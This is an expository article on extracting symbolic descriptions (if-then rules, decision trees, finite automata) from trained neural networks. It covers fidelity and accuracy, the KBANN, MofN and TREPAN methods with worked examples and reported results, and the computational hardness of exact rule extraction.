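# Extracting automata, rules and programs from trained neural networks

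## What it means to extract a symbolic description from a network

Extraction means producing a symbolic description of what a trained neural network computes. The description may be a set of if-then rules, a decision tree, a finite automaton or a program. A network's behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, which training adjusts until the network gives good answers on examples. The network can perform very well even when these numbers mean almost nothing to a reader. A rule or program is easier to work with because people can read it line by line, compare it with what they know and run it.

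*Rule Extraction* (Zhou, 2004) traces the work to the end of the 1980s, when Stephen Gallant built expert systems around neural networks and wrote a routine that extracted rules from a simple network to explain the system's conclusions. By the early 1990s, other researchers were extracting finite automata from networks that process sequences. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of networks, includes those automata in the field's history.

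Researchers have wanted such descriptions for several reasons. Craven's doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks* (1996), begins with verification: doctors who rely on a diagnostic system want to know how it reaches its answers before they trust it. They may also want an explanation of a particular case. A readable description helps with correction, since an engineer can edit or replace a single rule but can hardly do that with a single weight. It may also reveal a regularity that the network found in the data but no scientist had noticed. Learning rules directly from the data is often more sensible, but on some problems networks predicted better than methods that learn rules or trees, and extraction might keep that advantage. Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano (2026), in *Symbols and Neurons*, add a more recent legal reason, which is that the European Union's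 AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent.

### A network as arithmetic

A network is made of units. Each unit takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. The simplest activation function is a threshold, which outputs 1 if the sum is above zero and 0 otherwise. Most networks use smoother functions, such as the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which maps any sum s to a number between 0 and 1. Smoothness matters because training uses calculus to adjust every weight in the direction that reduces the error. The units form layers. The input layer holds the features of the case being processed, the output layer holds the answer, and the hidden layers between them compute intermediate quantities.

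Craven works through a single threshold unit with five yes-or-no inputs. Call them A to E. Their weights are 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, and the bias is −9, so the unit outputs 1 exactly when

6A + 4B + 4C + 0D − 4E − 9 > 0,

where each letter stands for 1 if the input is true and 0 if it is false. Three rules describe this unit completely. It outputs 1 if A, B and C are true; if A and B are true and E is false; or if A and C are true and E is false. Take the second rule. A and B contribute 10, which leaves 1 after the bias, and with E false nothing can pull the sum down again. Without the condition on E the sum could drop to −3, and the rule would no longer hold. Of the 32 possible inputs, the three rules cover 8.

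Extracting a symbolic description from one unit is easy, but a typical network of the 1990s had hundreds or thousands of weights, and the largest today have trillions. Craven explains that networks are also hard to describe because hidden units combine features in ways that depend on the values of other features, and because a concept that means something to a person may be spread over many units, each of which also helps represent other concepts.

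A recurrent network reads a sequence one symbol at a time. It keeps what it remembers in a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and updates that vector at every step:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), x(t)).

Here x(t) is the symbol at step t, h(t−1) is the hidden state from the previous step, and f is a fixed function made of weights and activations like those above. The network applies the same f at every step, so it can process a sequence of any length.

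A transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and Claude, processes the positions of a sequence together using an operation called attention. Each position computes a query and compares it with a key at every position it can attend to. Each of those positions also supplies information, called its value, and the better its key matches the query, the more of that value the querying position receives. Ordinary layers of units then process the result at each position separately.

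### Four kinds of description

A rule set is a collection of if-then statements that give the output when certain conditions hold, such as the three rules for Craven's unit. Those three rules can also be written as a single line, "A, and at least two of B, C and not-E". This line contains an M-of-N rule, which fires when at least M of N listed conditions hold.

A decision tree arranges the conditions as successive tests. Each case starts at the root, follows the branch that matches the result of each test, and stops at a leaf, which gives the answer. Every path from root to leaf is equivalent to a rule. A tree for the same unit could begin with A. If A is false, the answer is 0. If A is true, the tree tests B, then C, and tests E only when exactly one of B and C is true.

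Rules and trees suit inputs with a fixed number of features. For sequences the classic target is the finite automaton, or DFA (deterministic finite automaton). Formally, a DFA consists of five things:

- a finite set Q of states;
- a finite alphabet Σ of symbols;
- a transition function δ, which takes a state and a symbol and returns the next state;
- a start state q₀ in Q;
- a set F of accepting states, a subset of Q.

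The machine begins in q₀, applies δ once for each symbol, and accepts the string if it ends in a state in F.

A machine with two states can accept exactly those strings of 0s and 1s, of any length, that have an even number of 1s. It can be drawn as two circles labeled Even and Odd. Even is both the start state and the only accepting state. From each circle, an arrow marked 0 loops back to the same circle, and an arrow marked 1 leads to the other one. On the string 1011, the machine moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, goes back to Even and ends in Odd, so it rejects the string, which has three 1s.

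The update of a DFA, q(t) = δ(q(t−1), x(t)), has the same form as the update of a recurrent network, except that q(t) comes from a finite list and the hidden vector h(t) can be any point in a continuous space. A recurrent network trained on the even-number task might have one hidden value that is near 0.1 after an even count and near 0.9 after an odd one, or it might spread the distinction over dozens of values. Extracting an automaton from the network requires deciding which hidden vectors count as the same state.

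The last target, a program, is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute, with variables, conditions and loops. For the even-number task, a program could set a variable to "even", flip it at every 1 and report the final value. Programs can express everything the other three targets can, and more. For example, a program with a counter can check whether brackets balance at any depth of nesting, which no finite automaton can do. Some researchers extract Python programs, while others extract programs in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror those of a transformer.

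### Fidelity and accuracy

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed four measures of quality that later authors widely adopted. Two of them are easy to confuse. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the extracted description gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which an output is correct for the task, whatever the network's output may be. In Zhou's notation, with f_R for the extracted rules, f_N for the network and h for the correct answer,

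fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)],

accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)],

where x ranges over a set of test inputs.

Craven's unit shows how fidelity and accuracy can differ. Suppose the task is to output 1 whenever A is true together with B or C or both, regardless of E. The unit then errs on 4 of the 32 inputs, those where A and E are true and exactly one of B and C is, so its accuracy is 28/32, or 87.5%. The three rules reproduce the unit exactly, including its errors, so they have 100% fidelity and 87.5% accuracy. The simpler rule "A, and B or C" has 100% accuracy but only 87.5% fidelity. It is a better classifier than the unit, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know what the unit does when E is true.

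Wherever the network is wrong, a description can match the network or be correct, but not both. Zhou calls this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma. It can arise in practice, since several groups had found that their extracted rules did better on new examples than the networks they came from. Zhou recommends deciding on the purpose first. Someone who wants a readable classifier and will throw the network away should look at accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand a network that stays in use should look at fidelity and ignore accuracy, and should treat it as a defect if the rules outperform the network.

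Even perfect fidelity means only that the outputs match. Two systems can agree on every input but compute their answers by different steps, as Barez and colleagues stress when discussing simplified stand-ins for networks. For example, a table of all 32 answers would match Craven's unit exactly without computing a weighted sum.

### Fidelity on which inputs?

A fidelity figure is an average, and it changes with the inputs that go into it. Here is the simple rule "A, and B or C" again, compared with the unit on three different sets of inputs:

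| Inputs tested | Number of inputs | Disagreements | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | 32 | 4 | 87.5% |
| E false | 16 | 0 | 100% |
| A and E both true | 8 | 4 | 50% |

If E rarely occurs in the available data, a tester will report nearly perfect fidelity and have no warning of what happens when E becomes common.

The same thing happens in real networks. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets and then simplified them, for instance by compressing the queries and keys of one attention layer to as few as four dimensions. On strings whose bracket pattern had occurred in training, the compressed version made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time. On new patterns, the original remained nearly perfect, but the compressed version's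 predictions differed from it considerably. Another simplification, which forced each position to attend to just one other, also differed from the original, but by doing slightly better on deeply nested strings. These were simplified networks rather than rules or automata, but an extracted description could also match the original network on familiar inputs and differ from it on new ones.

The choice of inputs becomes harder still when the network controls something, because its outputs then affect its later inputs. Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?*, distinguishes fidelity on the situations that the original controller encounters from fidelity on those that the extracted one encounters. A single different action can lead to a situation that the original would never have reached, and the two controllers' paths may then diverge further. Bewley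 recalls an experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving controllers. The largest trees scored above 99.9% on unseen test data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

### Comprehensibility and cost

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle also asked for comprehensibility, because a description is of little use if nobody can follow it. (Their fourth measure, consistency, is whether rules extracted after different training runs classify the same cases alike.) Researchers usually measure comprehensibility by counting the rules and the conditions in each. Making the rules easier to follow often reduces fidelity. *NN2Rules* (2022) describes a method whose full rule list agrees with the network on every input, because the method breaks the network down completely. Keeping only part of the list makes it easier to read but loses some fidelity.

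Counting rules is a crude measure, though. Stan and colleagues reviewed 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, and they note that a symbolic description is not necessarily understandable. Much depends on its size, its layout and whether its terms mean anything to the reader. Few of the studies tested their explanations on people.

Extracting rules can also take a lot of computation. With n yes-or-no features, there are 3^n possible rules that join conditions with "and", since a rule can require each feature to be true, require it to be false, or leave it out. Five features give 243 candidates, and fifty give about 7 × 10^23. Clever searches skip most of them, but Zhou cites a proof that extracting rules is NP-hard in many cases, which means that no one knows a method that stays fast on every instance as the problem grows.

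### Looking inside or asking questions

Methods also differ in how much of the network they use. Andrews, Diederich and Tickle called this translucency and classified methods by it. Weight-based extraction, which they called "decompositional", uses the network's internals. In its classic form, it finds rules for each hidden and output unit separately and then chains them together. For example, one rule might define a hidden unit as "A and B", and another might use that hidden unit as a condition for the output. Query-based extraction, which they called "pedagogical", uses only the network's outputs on chosen inputs. They called mixtures of the two "eclectic". A 1998 revision of the scheme added a separate class for methods that extract automata from recurrent networks, because these methods do not build up their result unit by unit. They still count as weight-based in the broader sense of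 using the network's internals, because they examine hidden states.

On Craven's unit, a weight-based method shows immediately that D can be dropped, because its weight is zero, and that A is indispensable, because B and C together reach only 8 against a bias of −9. A query-based method would establish the same facts by submitting inputs and observing the outputs. With five features, it can try all 32 possible inputs.

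The classic weight-based methods treat every hidden unit as either on or off, which is an approximation when the activation function is smooth, and some of them work only on networks trained in a special way. However, Craven notes that they usually need less computation than a search for rules that link inputs directly to outputs. Query-based methods work on almost any kind of network, and on other classifiers too. But fifty yes-or-no features allow about 10^15 different inputs, far too many to test, so the result depends heavily on which inputs the method tests.

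## If-then rules from networks that classify DNA

Between 1991 and 1993, Geoffrey Towell and Jude Shavlik at the University of Wisconsin developed a weight-based method that turns an expert's rough rules into a network, trains the network on examples, and then turns the trained network back into rules. They tried it on two problems from molecular biology, where textbooks provide rules that are partly right and laboratories provide classified examples.

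### From rules to a network

A program called KBANN, for Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks, builds the network. It turns each conclusion in the rules into a unit and each condition into a link into that unit (Towell and Shavlik, 1994, *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks*). A link has weight 4 if the condition must be true and −4 if it must be false. The unit's threshold is 4(P − ½), where P is the number of conditions that must be true. The threshold is the sum that the unit's inputs must exceed, and it equals the bias with its sign reversed.

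A unit can encode the rule "A if B, C, D and not E" with weights of 4 on B, C and D, a weight of −4 on E, and a threshold of 10. The weighted sum is 12 when all four conditions hold and 8 or less when any of them fails, so it exceeds the threshold only when the rule applies.

When several rules lead to the same conclusion, KBANN gives each rule its own hidden unit and adds a unit with threshold 2 that switches on if any of them does. A single unit could not replace these. If Y follows from conditions 1, 2 and 3, or from conditions 4, 5, 6 and 7, a unit connected to all seven would also respond to mixtures such as 1, 3, 4 and 7.

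KBANN next adds inputs that do not appear in the rules and connects each level of units to the next with weights close to zero. With these links, training can add conditions that the expert left out. KBANN trains the network with backpropagation, the standard method.

Using a network as an intermediate step improved accuracy. On the promoter recognition task, described below, KBANN needed about 15 training examples to come within five percentage points of the error rate it reached with 80. An ordinary network, with random starting weights, needed more than 50 to approach its own best level. KBANN's advantage disappeared with very large training sets, and on the second task the ordinary network was ultimately about two percentage points more accurate.

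### Listing the combinations that switch a unit on

Suppose that training leaves the four weights of unit A alone but lowers its threshold from 10 to 6. Which rules describe it now? Kazumi Saito and Ryohei Nakano in 1988, and LiMin Fu in 1991, had published methods that answer this by search. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call the general approach the subset method. It looks for sets of incoming links whose weights guarantee a sum above the threshold, whatever the other links carry. It tries single links, then pairs, then triples, and finally discards any rule that a more general one makes redundant. For unit A it finds four rules:

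- B, C and D
- B, C and not E
- B, D and not E
- C, D and not E

The signs of the weights cut the number of candidate rules for n conditions from 3^n to 2^n. A link with a positive weight can only help to switch the unit on, so the search never needs to consider its negation. The number of candidates still grows exponentially with n. Twenty links have about a million subsets, and the links from all 228 inputs of the promoter network to a single unit have about 4 × 10^68.

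A better search can save only so much time, because the list of rules can itself be very long. A unit that switches on when at least 10 of its 20 inputs are true needs 184,756 rules, one for every choice of ten. *An efficient algorithm for extracting Boolean functions*, a later thesis, presents an exact method for single units. After a short preparation, its running time is proportional to the length of the expression it produces, but for a unit with n inputs this can still take on the order of 2^n/√n steps in the worst case.

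Early researchers therefore limited the search. Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still extracted more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 outputs. Towell and Shavlik's version, SUBSET, instead limits how many combinations it collects at each unit. It returned about 300 rules for each DNA problem, and matching the networks more closely would have taken many more.

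### The MofN algorithm

Together, the four rules for unit A require that at least three of B, C, D and not-E hold. Towell and Shavlik noticed that SUBSET's output contained many such patterns and designed an algorithm, MofN, to look for them directly. MofN assumes that links with similar weights are interchangeable, so only the number of active links in a group matters.

Consider a unit with six inputs, whose weights are 6.1, 6.0, 6.0, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0, and a threshold of 10.9. It is a slightly smaller version of an example that Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, draw with four light links instead of three. MofN takes six steps:

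1. **Cluster the weights.** The algorithm repeatedly merges the two closest groups of links until no two groups lie within 0.25 of each other. Here it gets a heavy group (6.1, 6.0, 6.0) and a light group (1.1, 1.0, 1.0).
2. **Average.** Every link takes the mean weight of its group, about 6.03 or 1.03.
3. **Eliminate irrelevant groups.** One heavy input and all three light ones add up to 9.13, which is too little. Two heavy inputs add up to 12.07, which is enough without any light ones. The light group can never change the outcome, so the algorithm deletes it.
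4. **Re-optimise the thresholds.** Averaging and deleting can change when a unit switches on, so the algorithm freezes the weights and retrains only the thresholds. This unit needs no correction.
5. **Write the rule.** The unit becomes "on if 6.03 × (number of true heavy inputs) > 10.9".
6. **Simplify.** One true input gives 6.03 and two give 12.07, so the rule is "2 of the first 3".

With the original weights, the two weakest heavy inputs add up to 12.0, while the strongest heavy input and all the light ones add up to 9.2. The short rule therefore agrees with the unit on all 64 possible combinations of inputs.

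Step 3 is not always so safe. With five light links instead of three, one heavy input and the whole light group would reach about 11.2, so the light group would matter in that one situation. MofN then removes a group's contribution on each training example and deletes the group if this never changes the unit's state. A group that matters only for inputs missing from the training data is deleted too, and the extracted rule can be wrong on those inputs.

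Step 6 can also produce several rules. Towell and Shavlik give the example of a unit that switches on when 5.1 times the number of true inputs among B, C, D and E, plus 3.5 times the number among X, Y and Z, exceeds 10. Any of three combinations of true inputs switches it on: two from the first group, one from the first and two from the second, or all three from the second. If removing the weights would take more than five rules, MofN keeps the weighted sum.

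Because it handles groups rather than subsets, MofN's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links into a unit.

### Promoters and splice junctions

Promoters are short stretches of DNA before genes, where a protein called RNA polymerase attaches and starts copying the gene. The data consisted of 53 promoters and 53 other sequences from bacterial and viral DNA, each 57 nucleotides long. Each nucleotide is represented by one of the letters A, G, T and C, and the network had four input units for each position, one per letter. The 14 initial rules, taken from the biological literature, required matching patterns around 10 and 35 positions before the start of the gene, plus a "conformation" pattern meant to capture the twist of the molecule. These rules were so strict that they recognized none of the promoters, so their accuracy was 50%.

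Splice junctions are the points where cells of higher organisms cut unneeded stretches out of the copy of a gene. Towell and Shavlik used 1,000 of the 3,190 available examples for a task in which a network classified the middle of a 60-letter sequence as the start of such a stretch, its end, or neither. The textbook rules classified 61% correctly, mostly by labeling sequences "neither".

They compared MofN with SUBSET and with three systems that don't use neural networks. EITHER edits the initial rules directly. C4.5 learns a decision tree from the examples alone and converts it into rules. LINUS gives C4.5 the conclusions of the initial rules as extra features. For most systems, they ran tenfold cross-validation ten times, training on nine tenths of the examples and testing on the rest. EITHER's results came from its developer's thesis and covered only promoters.

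Towell and Shavlik published the error rates as bars on a chart, so the firm results are the statistical comparisons. On promoters, MofN's rules made significantly fewer errors on new examples than the rules from all four other methods, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of the networks. On splice junctions, the networks, MofN, C4.5 and LINUS were statistically indistinguishable, while SUBSET did much worse. Using a network therefore improved accuracy on only one of the two problems. Towell and Shavlik acknowledge that the promoter problem may have suited their method, because RNA polymerase attaches if enough chemical bonds form, no matter exactly which, and M-of-N rules express that naturally.

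In an earlier round of tests, the rules had been more accurate than the networks on both problems. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns chance patterns in its training examples along with the real pattern. Extraction deletes many weak links, which removes some of the chance patterns. When they changed the training procedure to reduce overfitting, the networks became about as accurate as the rules, whose accuracy hardly changed. This result supports their explanation.

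They also measured fidelity:

| Task | Method | All examples | Network right | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | SUBSET | 87% | 90% | 24% |
| Promoters | MofN | 99% | 98% | 10% |
| Splice junctions | SUBSET | 86% | 87% | 38% |
| Splice junctions | MofN | 93% | 95% | 31% |

The 99% must be slightly off, since an overall rate cannot be higher than both of the rates it averages. More importantly, these are the training examples that guided steps 3 and 4, so agreement on new sequences could well be lower. The last column matters to anyone who wants to use the rules to understand a network's mistakes, because the rules reproduced few of them. However, networks make few mistakes on their own training data, so these percentages are based on a small number of cases.

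### How readable the rules were

Towell and Shavlik describe the extracted rules as "human comprehensible". They judged this by comparing the number of rules and conditions with those in the experts' initial rule sets, and by reading the rules. They report no test in which biologists used the rules.

SUBSET did badly on rule-set size, with 322 rules and 1,582 conditions for promoters and 364 rules and 1,072 conditions for splice junctions. MofN produced fewer rules than the initial sets contained, with about the same total number of conditions. Its counts are a little low because they were taken before the simplification step, which can split one rule into several. MofN's rules were slightly longer than SUBSET's and had more negative conditions.

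For one promoter network with about 3,000 links, MofN extracted nine rules. Five of them still contained numerical weights, and even a rule without weights takes some effort. One of the initial rules for the region near position −10 had required T at position −12, A at −11 and T at −7. After training it read, in words:

- at least two of C at −12, A at −11 and T at −7;
- and none of A or G at −12, C, G or T at −11, and C or G at −7.

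The negative conditions force position −11 to be A. The other two positions can then be T and T, as in the original rule, C and T, or C and A. Training had kept the expert's pattern and added two variants, but a reader has to work through the overlapping conditions to see this. Towell and Shavlik call the rule set "somewhat murky" and point out that biologists already used something similar, tables that give each letter at each position a weight.

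The rules were also informative about biology, since they showed that the network had learned to ignore the conformation patterns entirely. EITHER, which works quite differently, dropped these patterns too, so the omission probably reflects the data and not a quirk of extraction.

### On-off units and stable meanings

MofN depends on every hidden and output unit being almost fully on or almost fully off, but the networks do not start out that way. When all the conditions of a KBANN rule hold, the unit's sum exceeds its threshold by 2, which the logistic function turns into 0.88. If two such units feed a third that requires both, the third reaches only 0.74. The extracted rules would treat all of these values as 1. Training usually pushes the units closer to the extremes, and in step 4 MofN also makes the activation function at least five times steeper, so it behaves more like a switch.

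Rules were harder to extract from units that did not start with one. Towell, Craven and Shavlik (1991), in *Constructive Induction in Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added five hidden units to the splice-junction network, each connected to a stretch of 20 letters, with starting weights near zero. The new units improved accuracy, but some of them did not settle into on or off, so the researchers had to steepen their activation functions gradually during training. The extracted rules then did slightly better on new examples than the network.

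Those added units also had no names, so Towell and colleagues labelled each one by the region it took input from. MofN also assumes that a hidden unit keeps the meaning the initial rule gave it after training. The label "Minus10" on an extracted rule comes from the expert's rule set, and the algorithm never checks that it still fits. Towell and Shavlik inspected trained networks and found that the meanings were usually stable. They warn, however, that if a network lacks a concept it needs, training will adapt an existing unit to represent it, making the old label misleading. A fidelity score would not reveal this, because it depends only on the final outputs.

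To test how wrong the initial rules could be, they used the MONKS problems, two artificial tasks with 432 possible cases and known correct rules. They damaged the correct rules by deleting, adding or swapping conditions, built networks from the damaged versions, and trained them. One task was to recognize cases with exactly two of six properties. Of 15 damaged versions of its rule, seven produced networks that could not learn their training examples, and swapping a single necessary condition for an irrelevant one was enough to cause this. The failures on this task came in training rather than extraction, since MofN recovered the correct rule whenever a network learned the task.

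Networks that start from random weights violate both assumptions, so the original MofN does not apply to them. Craven and Shavlik extended it in 1993 with a training penalty that pushes weights into clusters. Sebastian Thrun's *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations* describes a method for networks that spread a concept over many units. The method gives each unit a range of possible activations instead of treating it as on or off. To test a rule, it assumes that the conditions hold and the conclusion fails, then narrows the ranges step by step. If the ranges become contradictory, the rule is proved. Craven's TREPAN ignores the network's hidden units and uses only its outputs in response to queries.

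### Why the smallest rule set is hard to find

Golea (1996), in *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying*, showed that finding the smallest set of if-then rules that exactly reproduces a trained feedforward network is NP-hard, which limits what any of these methods can guarantee.

KBANN's translation offers a simple way to see why. The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. No fast general solution is known. A KBANN-style translation with threshold units turns the formula into a network of similar size that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true. The smallest rule set for output 1 is empty exactly when no choice makes the formula true. Anyone who could quickly extract that rule set could therefore solve satisfiability quickly, by checking whether it was empty.

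The hardness applies to the worst case and to rule sets that are both exact and as small as possible. MofN avoids it by guaranteeing neither exactness nor minimal size. Checking whether a given rule holds for a network is also hard in general, and *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) proves that it is co-NP-complete. One counterexample is enough to show that a rule is false, but no known method can always confirm quickly that no counterexample exists.

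Even unlimited computing time would not always produce a single best rule set. Lehmann, Bader and Hitzler proved in *Extracting Reduced Logic Programs from Artificial Neural Networks* that if a network's behaviour can be described by rules without "not", there is exactly one such rule set with nothing redundant in it. If rules may contain "not", there can be more than one. For example, suppose a network outputs 1 when three inputs a, b and c are not all equal. The rules "a and not b", "b and not c" and "c and not a" describe it completely, and so do "b and not a", "c and not b" and "a and not c". Both sets are as short as possible, and they have no rule in common.

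## Decision trees grown by questioning the network

MofN needs units that are almost fully on or off, and links whose weights fall into groups. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, got rid of both requirements with TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree from the network's answers alone. (The name also stands for "trees parroting networks".)

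TREPAN treats extraction as a learning problem. Most learning programs have a fixed set of examples, but TREPAN can query the network, called the oracle, for the class of any input. The network may misclassify some inputs, but TREPAN takes its classifications as correct because the goal is to describe the network. In one experiment, Craven used an ensemble of 20 networks as the oracle.

### How TREPAN grows a tree

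C4.5 and similar programs start with all the training examples at the root, choose the test that best separates the classes, send the examples down the branches and repeat. TREPAN follows the same outline after replacing each example's label with the network's answer. However, it expands one leaf at a time, choosing the leaf N with the highest score

f(N) = reach(N) × (1 − fidelity(N)).

Here reach(N) is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at N, and fidelity(N) is the share of those on which the tree agrees with the network. A leaf that receives 40% of inputs and agrees with the network on 90% of them scores 0.04, while a leaf that receives 5% and agrees on half scores 0.025. TREPAN expands the 40% leaf because more of the tree's disagreements with the network occur there.

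Before choosing a test at a node, TREPAN collects a minimum number of labelled inputs, which is 1,000 in the original paper and 10,000 in Craven's thesis. If too few training examples reach the node, it generates more inputs and uses the network to label them. To make these inputs realistic, it estimates each feature's distribution from the training data and samples each feature separately. This ignores correlations between features. TREPAN recovers some of them by re-estimating the distributions from the examples at a node when those examples differ significantly from the ones higher up the tree.

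The generated inputs must also satisfy every test on the path to the node. In Craven's example, an input reaches a node only if x₁ is above 0.4 and at least one of two conditions holds: x₁ is below 0.6, or x₂ is true. Suppose that x₁ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that x₂ is true half the time. TREPAN restricts x₁ to the range from 0.4 to 1, where it has a 1/3 chance of being below 0.6. It then picks one of the two conditions to enforce, with odds in proportion to their probabilities of 1/3 and 1/2, and draws the remaining values without enforcing the other condition. Every input drawn this way reaches the node, but both conditions hold in 40% of them, compared with 25% of the inputs that would reach the node if sampled without these constraints.

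TREPAN can use M-of-N expressions as tests. It first finds the single condition whose split most reduces uncertainty about the class, then tries adding more conditions. For example, it can expand "2 of {a, b}" to "2 of {a, b, c}" or "3 of {a, b, c}". It rejects additions that do not significantly change how the test divides the inputs. No feature may appear in two M-of-N tests on the same path, because generating an input that passes all the tests on that path could then require solving a hard satisfiability problem.

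A node becomes a final leaf when the network very probably gives the same answer to almost every input there. TREPAN keeps drawing inputs until it meets a second class or has seen

m = z²(1 − ε)/ε

identical answers, where ε is the share of exceptions it tolerates and z depends on the required confidence. With ε at 5% and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and 52 identical answers are enough. The user can also limit the number of tests in the tree, and TREPAN can return whichever intermediate tree agrees best with the network on held-out examples.

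The extra inputs help rule out features that fit the network's answers only by chance. One of Craven's datasets covers 303 heart patients, and five even splits would leave nine or ten of them at each node. Suppose eight examples reach a node, each with 57 yes-or-no features at even odds, and the network's answer there depends on only one of these features. Each irrelevant feature has a 1 in 128 chance of matching all eight answers or reversing all eight. With 56 irrelevant features, the chance that at least one does so is about 36%. A program given only the eight examples can't distinguish such a feature from the real one. With 1,000 labelled inputs, such a coincidence is practically impossible.

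### Results on six tasks

Craven compared TREPAN with C4.5 and ID2-of-3+, two programs that learn trees directly from data. ID2-of-3+ is an improved version of a program that uses M-of-N tests. The last column of the table gives the average number of tests per tree for C4.5, ID2-of-3+ and TREPAN, in that order.

| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | ID2-of-3+ accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Tests per tree |
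|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.4% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 94.1% | 153 / 63 / 9 |
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 74.6% | 76.2% | 83.2% | 96.0% | 16 / 13 / 11 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2% | 80.9% | 85.3% | 83.9% | 91.0% | 88 / 137 / 26 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% | 89.1% | 7 / 13 / 12 |
| Telephone faults | 65.3% | 60.7% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 89.3% | 35 / 215 / 10 |
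| Party of US representatives | 92.2% | 89.7% | 90.8% | 91.3% | 96.8% | 11 / 7 / 12 |

These figures come from examples that the extraction never used, unlike the fidelity figures for MofN. TREPAN's trees were more accurate than both kinds of directly learned tree on five tasks, significantly so on three (protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults). ID2-of-3+ did significantly better on word stress, which Craven attributes largely to the limit of 31 tests on TREPAN's trees. Craven chose tasks on which networks beat tree learners, so the table doesn't show how often extraction is worthwhile.

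Some of the agreement also arises simply because both the tree and the network are usually right. On the voting task, the network errs on 7.8% of cases and C4.5's tree, built without using the network, errs on 10.3%. With two classes, they can disagree only where exactly one of them errs, so they agree on at least 82% of cases. TREPAN's 96.8% agreement is higher, but it should be compared with 82% rather than zero.

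High fidelity also doesn't ensure that a description keeps the network's predictive advantage. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) approximated networks with linear models on tasks with numerical outputs. In several cases, linear models that closely matched the network predicted worse than ones trained directly on the data.

TREPAN's trees can look more readable than they are when judged by their number of tests. The first test in the voting tree is easy to follow. It predicts "Democrat" if a representative cast at least three of six listed votes, such as one for the budget resolution. But a typical tree for protein-coding DNA has only two tests, and a reader must check whether at least 11 of 13 conditions hold, then whether at least 14 of 28 others do. On promoters, TREPAN's trees mentioned about 106 conditions on average, compared with 7 for C4.5's.

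Craven then removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. Without generated inputs, fidelity fell on heart disease, word stress and promoters, and hardly changed on protein-coding DNA (where training data were plentiful) or voting. On telephone faults, fidelity rose from 89.3% to over 95%. The features in that task depend heavily on one another, so drawing them separately had produced misleading inputs. Drawing all values with equal probability was even worse on this task, and reduced fidelity on heart disease and word stress too. M-of-N tests gave higher fidelity for the same number of tests on most tasks. Expanding the best leaf first made almost no difference to fidelity, though it lets the user control the tree's size more precisely.

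### Predicting an exchange rate

Craven later applied TREPAN to a network that Andreas Weigend and colleagues had trained, without planning to extract rules from it, to predict daily changes in the Dollar–Mark exchange rate. The aim was to describe when the network predicted a rise and when it predicted a fall. On 216 test days, the network predicted the direction correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for TREPAN's tree, 59.3% for ID2-of-3+ and 52.8% for C4.5. C4.5's result was no better than assuming that each day would repeat the previous day's direction. Its tree had 103 tests, while TREPAN's had 5.

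According to the abstract of *Understanding Time-Series Networks*, an article on this case, TREPAN's tree is as accurate as the network, but the directly learned trees are not. The evidence for the second claim is weak, because TREPAN's tree was right on only about three more days than the tree from ID2-of-3+, and none of the differences was significant at the 5% level.

Fidelity was only about 80%, and the tree's tests after the first barely improved it. However, in simulated trading the tree's profits and losses followed the network's closely. Craven attributes this to the tree capturing the larger predicted moves, while many of the network's other predictions were close to zero, where a tiny change turns a predicted rise into a predicted fall. A tree extracted from an elevator controller likewise disagreed with its network mainly where stopping and continuing had nearly equal predicted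 value. In both cases, simply counting disagreements exaggerates their importance.

### Proving a rule with intervals

TREPAN takes relatively little computation, but its guarantees are limited. With m inputs at a node, n features and at most v values per feature, expanding the node takes at most on the order of m²n³v² steps, which grows much more slowly than the number of possible rules, 3^n. *CORTEX* (2025) recounts a comparison in which TREPAN had the best average performance of several extraction methods but needed more computation than C4.5. TREPAN provides a statistical assurance for only some leaves, and only for inputs like those it generates. Exact agreement is hard to establish even for simpler models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees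 is NP-hard.

Thrun's validity interval analysis can prove that a rule holds for every input in a region. It works forwards and backwards through the network, narrowing each unit's range of activations until a contradiction appears.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1. One hidden unit outputs x, another outputs 1 − x, and the network answers "yes" if the two add up to more than 0.6. They always add up to 1, so the answer is always "yes". Working forwards alone cannot establish this, because each hidden value lies between 0 and 1 and their sum could apparently be anything from 0 to 2. Thrun's method instead supposes that the answer is "no":

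1. The hidden values then add up to at most 0.6. Since neither is negative, each is at most 0.6.
2. If x is at most 0.6 and 1 − x is at most 0.6, x lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Both hidden values are then at least 0.4, so they add up to at least 0.8. This contradicts step 1.

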